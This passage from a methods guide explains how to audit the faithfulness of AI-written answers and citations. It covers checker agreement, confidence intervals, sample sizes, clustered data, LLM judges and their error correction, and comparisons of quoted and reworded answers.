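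Most of the professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) also shared responsibility for the final verdict, and one from Poland saw agreement among colleagues as a protection against bias. Agreement protects less well if a junior checker defers to a senior one, which is another reason to record separate labels before any discussion. In an audit with student checkers, the person running the study should break ties only after both students have written down their reasons.

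### Cohen's kappa, and why rare errors lower it

The percentage of claims on which two checkers agree can be misleading. If 95% of claims are supported, two people who mark everything "supported" without reading will agree every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each checker assigned labels at random in the same proportions they actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance.

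Suppose checkers A and B label 100 claims. They both call 80 supported and 8 unsupported, and the other 12 split evenly.

| | B: supported | B: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: supported** | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| **A: unsupported** | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| **Total** | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The two checkers agree on 88 of 100 claims, so *p*ₒ is 0.88. Each calls 86% of the claims supported, so by chance both would choose "supported" 0.86 × 0.86 = 74% of the time and "unsupported" 0.14 × 0.14 = 2% of the time. That makes *p*ₑ about 0.76, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or 0.50, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

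As errors become rarer, checkers would agree more often by chance, which leaves less room for them to do better than chance. In each row below, the checkers agree on 88 of 100 claims, and their 12 disagreements are evenly split.

| Both "supported" | Both "unsupported" | Chance agreement | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 44 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 80 | 8 | 76% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 86 | 2 | 85% | 0.18 | 0.86 |

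Real studies show the same effect. In a study by Rehman and colleagues, checkers agreed on whether a statement was supported for 95.4% of one set of 131 statements, but kappa was only 0.60 because nearly all the statements were supported. Xu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.94 for their 100 verdicts, which implies almost the same raw agreement, about 95%. Chance agreement was only about 20% because they had chosen 20 verdicts for each of five labels.

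Kappa is almost uninformative when nearly all the ratings are the same. In one set of 30 statements from Rehman and colleagues, the checkers disagreed only once, but kappa was 0 because one checker had marked every statement as supported. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.01 for faithfulness ratings that averaged 4.78 out of 5, and attributes the low alpha to the lack of variation in the scores.

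Rehman and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of claims that the two checkers call unsupported. This estimate shrinks as errors become rarer, so AC1 can stay high even when the checkers disagree about which claims are unsupported. In the last row of the table, the checkers called 14 claims unsupported between them but agreed on only two. AC1 is still 0.86, so the low kappa is a better warning of their disagreement.

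The safest course is to publish all four counts from the table of labels along with kappa, so that readers can see how often the checkers agreed on which claims were unsupported. In the worked example, they agreed on 8 of the 20 claims that either had called unsupported. The audit's error rate could be from 8% to 20%, depending on how they settle the other 12.

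## How many answers to check, and how certain the error rate is

An audit measures the error rate in the answers the auditors checked. Readers usually want the rate in all the answers the system would give to similar questions, and a different sample would have produced a slightly different figure. Auditors therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that if they repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

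For a fairly common error, the usual interval is the observed rate *p* plus or minus a margin:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 40 of 400 checked answers contain an error, the error rate *p* is 0.10 and the number of answers *n* is 400. The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.09 / 400), or 2.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 7.1% to 12.9%.

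Rearranging the formula gives the number of answers needed for a chosen margin *d*:

*n* = 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

An auditor who expects an error rate of about 10%, perhaps from a trial run, and wants a margin of 2 percentage points needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004 = 864 answers. Halving the margin to 1 point requires four times as many answers, almost 3,500.

The margin of error is smaller if the auditor only wants the error rate for a fixed set of saved answers. Checking 400 of 1,000 saved answers multiplies the margin by √(1 − 400/1,000), which reduces it from 2.9 percentage points to 2.3.

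### Rare errors, and audits that find none

Worledge and colleagues found 3 out-of-context errors in 1,383 quoted citations, a rate of 0.22%. The usual formula gives a 95% interval from −0.03% to 0.46%, but an error rate can't be negative. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds only for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

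They recommend alternatives that include the Wilson interval. For *x* errors in *n* citations, its two ends are

(*x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84)

For 3 errors in 1,383:

1. Add 1.92 to the number of errors, which gives 4.92.
2. Work out the part under the square root: 3 × 1,380/1,383 + 0.96 = 3.95.
3. Take the square root and multiply by 1.96, which gives 3.90.
4. Subtract this from 4.92 and add it to 4.92, which gives 1.02 and 8.82.
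5. Divide both by 1,386.84.

The interval is about 0.07% to 0.64%, so the top is almost nine times the bottom.

Confidence intervals account for chance in choosing the sample, but not for wrong labels. In the same study, crowd workers flagged 16 of 1,466 quoted citations as faulty, and Worledge and colleagues overruled them on 13. The workers' count gives an error rate of 1.1%, with a Wilson interval of 0.7% to 1.8%, which doesn't overlap with the first interval. The researchers reviewed only the flagged citations, so they could lower the count but couldn't find errors the workers had missed. An auditor who reviews flagged items should also review a random sample of the items that passed.

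Labels from a language model add another source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors (the margin divided by 1.96) were 53% to 70% too small when calculated without accounting for factors such as the choice of model and the wording of its instructions.

If an audit finds no errors, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, as if the system never made a mistake. The "rule of three" gives a sensible upper limit instead:

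highest plausible rate = 3 / *n*

An auditor who checks 300 quotations and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/300, or 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would produce 300 correct quotations in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would have to check 3,000 quotations and find no errors.

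### Comparing two kinds of answer

Comparing two error rates takes more answers than estimating one. Auditors first choose the smallest difference that would matter to them, then the chance of detecting it if it exists, which statisticians call power. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number needed in each group is

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Distinguishing a 10% error rate from 15% takes 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 = 682 independent answers of each kind. Another common version of the formula gives 686, so about 690 of each is a safe target. Distinguishing 10% from 12% would take about 3,800 of each.

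These numbers assume that the two groups of answers come from different questions. An auditor can save a lot of work by checking a quoted and a reworded answer to the same question, because a confusing source will often cause errors in both. Suppose 100 questions give these results:

| | Reworded answer faithful | Reworded answer has an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quoted answer faithful** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
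| **Quoted answer has an error** | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The error rates are again 10% and 15%, but only the 11 questions where the two answers differ help to show which kind is better. If *b* and *c* are the shares of questions on which only one kind fails, the number of questions needed is

*n* = 7.84 × (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / (*b* − *c*)²

With 0.08 and 0.03, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1075 / 0.0025 = 337. The audit therefore needs two answers to each of about 340 questions, or 680 answers in total, instead of 1,380 answers to 1,380 questions.

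The saving depends on how often both answers fail on the same question. If their errors were unrelated, the formula would give 682 questions again. Bowyer and colleagues point out that pairing can reduce precision when results are negatively correlated. This could happen if quoting failed mainly on multi-step questions and rewording mainly on simple ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also recommends pairing and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. That advice comes from an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, but the example contains an arithmetic slip. With the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes, pairing halves the variance (the square of the standard error) instead of cutting it by a third, so 727 questions would be enough.

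If the budget is fixed, the auditor can estimate the smallest difference the audit is likely to detect. For paired answers, this is roughly 2.8 × √((*b* + *c*) / *n*), where *n* is the number of questions and *b* + *c* is the proportion with disagreement. With 150 questions and 11% disagreement, the smallest detectable difference is about 7.6 points, so the audit would probably miss a 5-point difference.

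Comparing more than two kinds of answer raises the risk of a false alarm. Five kinds make ten pairs, and ten independent tests with a 5% risk each would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that also calculates sample sizes, can apply Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 5%/10, the next smallest with 5%/9, and so on.

### When answers share a source

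All the formulas so far assume the items are independent. The 1,600 news summaries that Zhang and colleagues checked were not, because 16 systems each summarized the same 100 articles. If one article is full of pronouns that are hard to follow, several of its summaries will probably have the same problem.

The design effect measures how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of items per group. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if items in the same group are no more alike than items in different groups, and 1 if they always get the same result. With 16 summaries per article and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4, so the 1,600 summaries give the same precision as 400 independent ones. The margin of error grows by the square root of the design effect, so it doubles from about 2.3 to 4.5 points around the 30.3% rate.

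The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, and real correlations vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured 0.74 for versions of the same maths problem and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. In the news study, these values would give margins of 7.8 and 2.8 points. Zhang and colleagues published their data, so an auditor could calculate the actual correlation. The resulting interval would still apply only to the same 16 systems on similar articles.

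Citations in the same answer are also related. The 1,383 quoted citations come from at most 480 questions, or about three per question. If the correlation between citations in the same answer were 0.2, the design effect would be about 1.4, and the sample would be equivalent to about 1,000 independent citations. With that sample size and the same 0.22% rate, the Wilson interval widens to between 0.06% and 0.75%.

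Checking more answers is therefore usually better than checking more claims per answer. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 claims from 77 answers (13 claims each) give about as much information as 290 independent claims, while 1,000 claims from 250 answers (four each) give as much as 625. However, an auditor who wants the error rate per answer still has to check every claim in each answer, because checking only four claims in a longer answer doesn't show whether the whole answer is free of errors.

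### The cluster bootstrap

In practice, auditors rarely know the correlation, and their answers contain different numbers of claims. The cluster bootstrap avoids both problems by using a computer to imitate repeating the audit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes resampling whole questions as the standard remedy for data of this kind. The steps are:

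1. Group the labelled claims by question, or by article if several questions are about the same article.
2. Draw questions at random until there are as many as in the audit. The same question can come up more than once, and all its claims come with it each time.
3. Calculate the error rate in this new set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 rates. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95% interval.

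Suppose an audit covers four questions, A, B, C and D, whose answers contain 10, 5, 8 and 7 claims, with 2, 0, 1 and 0 errors. The audit's error rate is 3/30, or 10%. If the computer draws A, A, C and D, the new set has 5 errors in 35 claims, or 14.3%. To compare two kinds of answer, the auditor keeps both answers to each question together and records the difference between their error rates in each draw.

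The method needs many groups. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from 50 templates, 97% of the bootstrap intervals contained the true score. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, 85% did. For programming tasks from two software projects, only 53% of the intervals contained the true score. The 100 news articles should be enough groups, but five long reports would be too few, however many claims were taken from them.

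The bootstrap also fails when the checked answers contain no errors, since every resample then gives an error rate of zero. For very rare errors, the Wilson interval with a reduced sample size is safer.

### Checking more answers where errors are likely

A random sample may contain too few of the answers that matter most. In a random sample of 1,000 of Xu and colleagues' Google overviews, only about ten would answer health searches. An auditor can check extra answers from a group like this, then weight the results so that the group isn't overrepresented in the overall error rate.

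Suppose a company has 10,000 saved answers, of which 1,000 are medical, and an auditor checks 200 medical answers and 200 of the others. Each checked answer's weight is the number of answers it represents, which is the size of its group divided by the number checked in that group.

| Group | All answers | Checked | With errors | Weight | Estimated answers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 5 | 200 |
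| Other | 9,000 | 200 | 10 | 45 | 450 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 400 | 50 | | 650 |

The estimated error rate is 650/10,000, or 6.5%. Without the weights it would be 50/400, or 12.5%, which is almost twice as high.

The extra medical answers make the estimate of the medical error rate much more precise. The estimate is 20% with a margin of 5.5 points, compared with a margin of about 12 points for the 40 or so medical answers in a random sample of 400. But the estimate of the overall rate becomes slightly less precise, because each non-medical answer in the sample now represents 45 answers. To find the overall margin, the auditor multiplies each group's *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* by the square of its share of all answers, adds the results, takes the square root and multiplies by 1.96. This gives 2.8 points, compared with 2.4 for the random sample.

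If only the overall rate matters, it is best to divide the checks in proportion to each group's share multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's error rate. In this example, that means about 68 medical answers and 332 others, with a margin of 2.3 points. The auditor has to guess the error rates beforehand, so a small trial helps.

Every group needs some checks, including those that seem safe, because weighting can't account for answers that had no chance of selection. In one of Qiu's tests, each software project had the same chance of selection regardless of size, and the unweighted scores came out 3 to 4 points too low. A bootstrap should resample each group separately and apply the weights in each resample.

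### Why severity matters as well as frequency

A wrong release date for a song and a wrong dose of a medicine count equally in an error rate. Suppose checkers examine 1,000 claims from each of two systems and call an error serious if believing it could harm readers or cost them money.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 48 | 20 |
| Serious errors | 2 | 10 |
| **All errors** | 50 | 30 |

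System B makes fewer errors than System A but five times as many serious ones, so it would be a worse choice for medical questions. Combining minor and serious errors into a single score hides this difference. With lower scores being better, B beats A by 40 to 52 if a serious error counts as two minor ones, but A beats B by 58 to 70 if it counts as five.

Zhang and colleagues consider unclear references and misleading impressions less severe than wrong references and false connections, but all four count equally toward their 30.3%. An audit can avoid this by defining severity levels in the codebook and reporting a count for each. The serious errors need their own interval, which will often be wide. For system A's 2 in 1,000, it runs from 0.05% to 0.73%.

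### The figures an audit report must state

1. The number of questions, answers, claims and citations checked, and the number of refusals.
2. How the auditor chose the answers, how many there were to choose from, and the size and weight of each group.
3. The error rate per claim and per answer for each kind of answer, with the counts behind it.
4. Citation precision and citation coverage, with the rule for partial support and a separate count of missing citations.
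5. A 95% interval for every rate, the method used, and the number of independent groups. Miller recommends printing the number of groups beside the number of questions.
6. For a comparison, the difference between the rates, its interval, and the number of questions on which both answers failed, only one did, or neither did.
7. The number of errors under each label and at each level of severity.
8. The number of claims nobody could check, with the lowest and highest error rates they allow.
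9. The four counts of agreement and disagreement between checkers before any discussion, with kappa.
10. The smallest difference the audit was designed to detect, and whether the auditor set the sample size before seeing any results.

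## Using language models to extend a manual audit

Checking by hand usually limits an audit to a few thousand claims. Xu and colleagues covered 98,020 in their study of Google's AI Overviews, which would have taken one person about 3,300 hours at two minutes per claim. They instead used a model judge, a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim, and had people check a sample of its decisions. How far to trust the resulting error rate depends on how the auditors chose that sample and what the people checking it could see.

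### The usual procedure

1. A model splits each answer into claims that make sense alone.
2. The model, or a search program, finds the relevant evidence. Xu and colleagues gave their model the full text of every cited page they had saved. Searching for likely passages first is cheaper, but the judge may then miss support elsewhere on the page.
3. The model gives each claim a label and copies out the words that justify it. A text search can confirm that those words are really on the page.
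4. People label a sample of the same claims, and the auditor compares the two sets of labels.

Xu and colleagues used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast both to split answers into claims and to give each claim one of five labels. Two labels counted as supported: "clear" (the pages state the claim directly) and "vague" (they support it only in broader terms). The other three counted as unsupported: "ambiguous" (the pages conflict), "incorrect" (a page contradicts the claim) and "omitted" (no page mentions it). The instructions also told the model to check that each number belonged to the same person or thing in the source as in the claim, because a judge can easily miss that two correct figures have been swapped.

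### Claims that never reach the judge

To test how well the model split overviews into claims, two people compared its list of claims with the text of 100 overviews. They found 24 of the 1,379 claims faulty, a precision of 98.3%. None of the 24 added information that wasn't in the overview. Half couldn't be understood on their own, and the rest either combined several facts or described a source instead of the world.

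But the model had also left out 273 facts. It captured 83.2% of the facts in the overviews (its recall), and 62 of the 100 overviews had at least one fact missing from the list. The judge could not flag the missing facts because it never received them. If they were as well supported as the others, leaving them out would not change the error rate. If they were unsupported twice as often, the overall rate of 11.0% would rise to almost 13%.

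Many validations can't detect this problem. *GANDR* (2026) describes a tool that checks the claims in AI-written legal answers. Two people with legal training labelled 148 of its claims without seeing its verdicts. The tool had flagged 87.5% of the claims they found faulty, and 80.2% of its flags were right. But the annotators saw only claims that the tool's own splitter had produced, so *GANDR* reports the 87.5% as an upper limit. If the splitter lost 17% of the facts, such a tool would catch about 73% of the faulty ones. For the validation sample, people should write their own list of claims before they see the model's.

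### What 98 matches out of 100 establish

To test the model's verdicts, Xu and colleagues drew 20 for each label, and two people relabelled all 100. After these two settled their disagreements, their labels matched the model's in 98 cases. They agreed with every "ambiguous", "incorrect" and "omitted" verdict, and with 19 of the 20 verdicts each for "clear" and "vague".

Checking an equal number of claims per label ensures that the rare labels get tested, but it provides very little evidence about the common one. "Clear" covers 82,933 claims, or 84.6% of the total, and its accuracy estimate comes from 20 checks. Of those 20 verdicts, 19 were correct, which gives a Wilson interval of 76% to 99%. The number of wrong "clear" verdicts in the full study could therefore plausibly be between about 700 and 19,600.

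It also matters what kind of mistakes they were. Xu and colleagues describe both errors as the model being "too generous with supported claims", but they don't report which labels the people chose instead. If the "clear" claim should have been "vague", the error rate doesn't change. The "vague" claim is harder to explain in this way. Every label stricter than "vague" counts as unsupported, so if the model really was too generous there, it hid an unsupported claim. On the other hand, "supported claims" suggests that both claims did have support. The description doesn't settle the matter, and the possible answers have very different consequences:

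| What the two errors were | Unsupported claims overall | Share of these that the model caught |
|---|---|---|
| Neither hid an unsupported claim | 11.0% | 100% |
| Only the "vague" verdict hid one | 11.3% | 98% |
| Both verdicts hid one | 15.5% | 71% |

These figures assume that exactly 5% of the "clear" and "vague" verdicts are wrong. The last row shows that a judge could match people on 98 of 100 verdicts and still miss more than a quarter of the unsupported claims.

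Even confusing "clear" with "vague" can matter. One example of "vague" support in the model's instructions is the claim that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera system, with a source that mentions only "several hardware upgrades". This counts as support, but it fails the "according to" test because the source doesn't mention the camera. A strict checker would reject at least some of the 4.4% of claims labeled "vague".

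### When people see only the evidence the model chose

The people in this test worked from the pages that the model had matched to each claim, so they could miss relevant pages that the model had not matched.

The problem is worst for "omitted". The model was instructed to leave the list of matched pages empty for these claims, so if the people checking them followed the described procedure exactly, they had nothing to read and could hardly disagree. They may have opened all the cited pages anyway, since their own rule for "omitted" requires that no cited page address the claim. If they didn't, the score of 20 out of 20 is very little evidence that the model applied the label correctly. This matters because "omitted" accounts for 63% of the claims counted as unsupported in the study.

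An auditor can avoid both problems by giving people every cited page and having them check many more of the common verdicts. If people checked 300 "clear" verdicts and found 15 wrong, the error rate would again be 5%, but the interval would shrink to between 3% and 8%.

Hirsch and colleagues' method, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, takes a sentence written by one agent in a research system and searches everything that agent had received for supporting passages. It checks that the passages are exact copies, that together they support the sentence, and that the right citations came with them. For the human check, annotators saw the agent's full inputs and chose one of six labels themselves. Two graduate students from a pool of four labelled each of 50 sentences, and a third settled any disagreements.

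The method chose the same label as the people for 38 of 50 sentences (76%), with a wide interval of 63% to 86% and a kappa of 0.62. The task was harder than Grok's, so this doesn't mean that GPT-5 mini is a worse judge. Several labels depend on tracing a citation through an agent's notes, and the students reached a kappa of only 0.71 before the third one stepped in. An exact match is also a strict standard, because mistaking one kind of citation error for another counts as a failure even though both labels mark the sentence as faulty. But people who can see all the evidence have more chances to disagree with the model, so 76% may be the more realistic figure for a judge that has to explain what went wrong.

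All 50 sentences came from one of the three systems in the study, Nvidia's AI-Q. The method also excludes any sentence for which it repeatedly fails to find valid supporting passages, and those may be the difficult ones.

### The same answers, different error rates

A model judge's verdict depends heavily on how much of the source it receives. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to support every claim with an exact quotation. A program checked the wording of the quotations. A model judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then received only the question, the claim and the quotations.

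With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 98.0% of claims came with an exact quotation, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of claims. For example, one answer recommended low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation" to prevent pre-eclampsia, but the quotation gave only the dose and purpose, not the starting week. When the researchers had DeepSeek search the guideline sections for the missing details, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. The 37.1% figure measures how often a reader can verify a claim from the quotation alone, while the 85.1% figure is closer to the faithfulness that a manual audit measures.

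This judge agreed with human labellers about as well as they agreed with each other. Two of the authors labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts. Its kappa with them was 0.86 and 0.81, and their kappa with each other was 0.85. It agreed less with other models. On the full set of answers, its kappa was 0.79 with GPT-5 mini and 0.65 with Grok 4.3.

Changing the judge can change an audit's result severalfold. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) ran judges of different strictness on the same AI-written science reports. The most lenient judge marked about 3% of citations as unsupported, while a strict one marked between 14% and 18%. The judges mostly agreed about which citations were supported, but when one flagged a citation, another passed it 60% to 80% of the time. Much of the strict judge's higher rate came from false alarms.

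The gap was even wider in a test of ways to repair faulty answers. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) took 916 answers that a detector had flagged as containing unsupported material. For each answer, they tried deleting the doubtful claims, replacing them with sentences copied from the source, and rewriting them. They then used three open models to check whether each version still contained anything unsupported.

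| Judge | Original answers | Claims deleted | Claims replaced | Claims rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, so the finding that deletion removes the most unsupported material is fairly secure. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because deletion lowered the rate by 39 points with Qwen as the judge and by 4 with Gemma.

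False alarms explain much of this. The answers came from RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators marked unsupported passages. The annotators found nothing wrong with 176 of the 916 answers, but Qwen passed only 25.6% of these, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%. Some of the flags may be correct, marking errors that the annotators missed. These were also unusually difficult cases, since each had already fooled the detector, and the judges date from 2024. Still, the results show that false alarms build up when a judge labels whole answers. The answers contained about nine claims on average. If a judge wrongly flagged 10% of supported claims and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 60% of clean answers with nine claims.

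One of the replacements is unrelated to the claim it replaced, a fault that none of these judges checked for. An answer about a restaurant contained the unsupported claim that "the ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements", and the program replaced it with a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence passes a test of support because it is a faithful copy, and Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that their own measures count it as retained content. A judge that has to supply evidence can make the same mistake by copying a real sentence on another subject, so people should read the evidence as well as the label.

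### Quotations out of context

Zhang and colleagues compared ExtEval with FactCC and four other measures common in 2022, using news summaries made of copied text. The table shows the correlation between each measure and the problems people found, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Measure | What it does | All five problems | Misleading impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | Counts shared pairs of words | −0.04 | 0.03 |
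| DAE | Tests the grammatical links between words | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| FactCC | Tests each sentence against the source | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| QuestEval | Compares answers to generated questions | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | Compares the meanings of words | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| ExtEval | Looks for broken references and connections | 0.54 | 0.04 |

No measure was much use for detecting summaries whose choice of sentences misled people. Even the part of ExtEval that compares emotional tone reached only 0.14 on its own.

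Current language models can read a whole page and should do better, but the newer tests do not directly measure how well they detect lost context. The judge in the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues receives no text around the quotation, so it could not detect this problem. It would pass the quiz sentence about property rights in India, since the quoted words fully support the claim. Hirsch and colleagues have a label for copied passages that lose necessary context. The model applies it by testing whether the full document supports the passage, but their human check covered only reworded sentences.

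Of the tests on real sources, Verma's legal test comes closest to this kind of audit. Models had to notice when a citation pointed to the wrong page of the right case. Even when set to reason at length, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of these errors in court opinions. Telling models to check whether the cited page supported the claim helped them catch more errors but also produced more false alarms.

Judges also have trouble when a source contains evidence on both sides. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models claims with mixed evidence and a "conflicting" label to use for them, but the models chose one side for 21% to 48% of the claims. In one case, a panel of three judges rejected the claim that face masks cause a lack of oxygen, with an average confidence of 96%, even though the evidence included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. People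 assigned the "conflicting" labels in an earlier project, and nobody has confirmed how reliable those labels are. But when two of the models were asked separately whether the evidence was mixed, they recognized the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases they had got wrong.

That result suggests giving the judge the full page and asking it the questions from the manual context check separately, before it assigns a label. Auditors can test this on a mix of sound quotations and quotations with known faults. Until a judge passes such a test, people need to do the context check on quotations.

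### Correcting the error rate for the judge's mistakes

If auditors know how often a judge makes mistakes, they can correct its error rate. They need two figures. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. The corrected rate is

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

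Suppose a judge flags 12% of claims as unsupported, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of unsupported claims is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. In 1,000 claims, about 93 are unsupported, and the judge correctly flags 75 of them. It also wrongly flags 45 of the 907 supported claims, for a total of 120.

When errors are rare, the result depends mainly on specificity, because most claims are supported and any of them could be flagged by mistake. With a specificity of 0.98 in this example, the true rate would be 12.8%. With 0.90, it would be 2.9%. Below 0.88, the formula gives a negative rate, so at least one of the figures is wrong for these claims.

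Mulakkayala and colleagues used a model to judge individual claims before making any repairs, and they could compare 6,921 of its verdicts with the passages people had marked. The model flagged 37.3% of the claims, more than twice the 17.4% that people had marked as unsupported. Its sensitivity was 0.858 and its specificity 0.729, and putting these into the formula gives 17.4%. The result has to match the human figure here because all the figures come from the same claims. In practice, auditors measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a small sample and apply the correction to the rest.

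A sample chosen by the judge's verdict, like the one in the AI Overviews study, doesn't give sensitivity and specificity directly. The auditor can instead weight the results, as with the extra medical answers in the previous section. Suppose people check 100 flagged claims and find 62 unsupported, then check 200 that passed and find 4 unsupported. The corrected rate is 0.12 × 62/100 + 0.88 × 4/200, or 9.2%. If the claims are independent, the margin of error is about 2.1 points. Checking 300 claims at random, without a model, would give a margin of about 3.3 points, and reaching 2.1 points would take more than 700 claims. The judge therefore saves over half of the manual work in this example.

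The correction for one kind of answer doesn't apply to another. With the same settings, the model that Mulakkayala and colleagues used flagged 49.6% of claims in answers to questions and 34.3% in summaries, partly because its confidence was much lower for the answers. Suppose quoted and reworded answers both have a true error rate of 10%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for both, but its specificity is 0.98 for quotations and 0.93 for rewordings. It will flag 9.8% of the quoted claims and 14.3% of the reworded ones, entirely because of the difference in specificity. To compare the two, an auditor needs people to check a separate sample of each.

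## What audits find when quoted and reworded answers are compared

Most audits that allow a comparison find more unsupported statements in reworded answers than in quoted ones, though the reasons are less clear. In the most direct test, Worledge and colleagues had people check both kinds of answer to the same questions, but the models they tested date from 2024. Other studies compare products that differ in many ways, or use a model to judge copying and summarizing inside a larger system.

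### Copying and citation precision in early 2023

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search tools in February and March 2023. The questions included old Google searches, Reddit posts less than five minutes old, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four trained crowd workers checked the answers. Most answers had one checker, but a sample of 250 had three, and pairs of checkers agreed on more than 82% of the judgements in that sample.

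On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence under the stricter rule for partial support. Results differed widely between tools.

| Tool | Coverage | Precision | Copying score | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 44.1 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 30.0 | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 22.3 | 4.56 |
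| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 28.6 | 4.62 |

The copying score is BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. Liu and colleagues used it to compare each supported sentence with the supporting passage that workers had pasted in. Bing Chat copied the most and had the highest precision. Across the four tools, the correlation between copying and precision was 0.80, and the researchers suggest that better precision may be largely a by-product of copying.

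This correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only four tools. With so few, two unrelated measures would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 20% of the time. The result also depends on Bing Chat, because the correlation among the other three tools is −0.41. Coverage doesn't follow the same pattern, since Perplexity copied the least and had the highest coverage.

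The workers found the tools with the best precision the least useful. For example, one All Souls question asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Bing Chat answered with statements taken from two pages about biological evolution. The statements were faithful to those pages but were not about society. YouChat gave a relevant answer with no citations.

Copying can answer a question only if someone has already written the answer. Average coverage was 66% for Google searches with a short answer in a Wikipedia paragraph, and 44% for the All Souls questions.

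### The same questions, from quotation to free rewriting

Worledge and colleagues put the same 480 questions to seven systems. Five used GPT-4 to produce the five kinds of answer, from lists of snippets to abstractive answers with added claims. The sixth used GPT-4 to answer without retrieval, then a Google tool to search for citations. The seventh was Gemini as it was in August and September 2024. These models are now old, so the differences between kinds of answer are more informative than the error rates.

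Citation precision stayed between 95% and 100% for the five kinds of answer built from chosen passages. Coverage fell as the rewording became freer. The rates below come from the published failure counts and are shares of the sentences in each row.

| Kind of answer | Sentences | Not fully supported | No citation | Cited, but not fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 1,381 | 9.7% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
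| Paraphrased | 1,288 | 11.3% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Entailed | 776 | 14.8% | 3.0% | 11.9% |
| Abstractive, with added claims | 907 | 23.8% | 10.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4 from memory, citations added later | 920 | 56.5% | 38.3% | 18.3% |
| Gemini | 1,391 | 83.2% | 69.7% | 13.4% |

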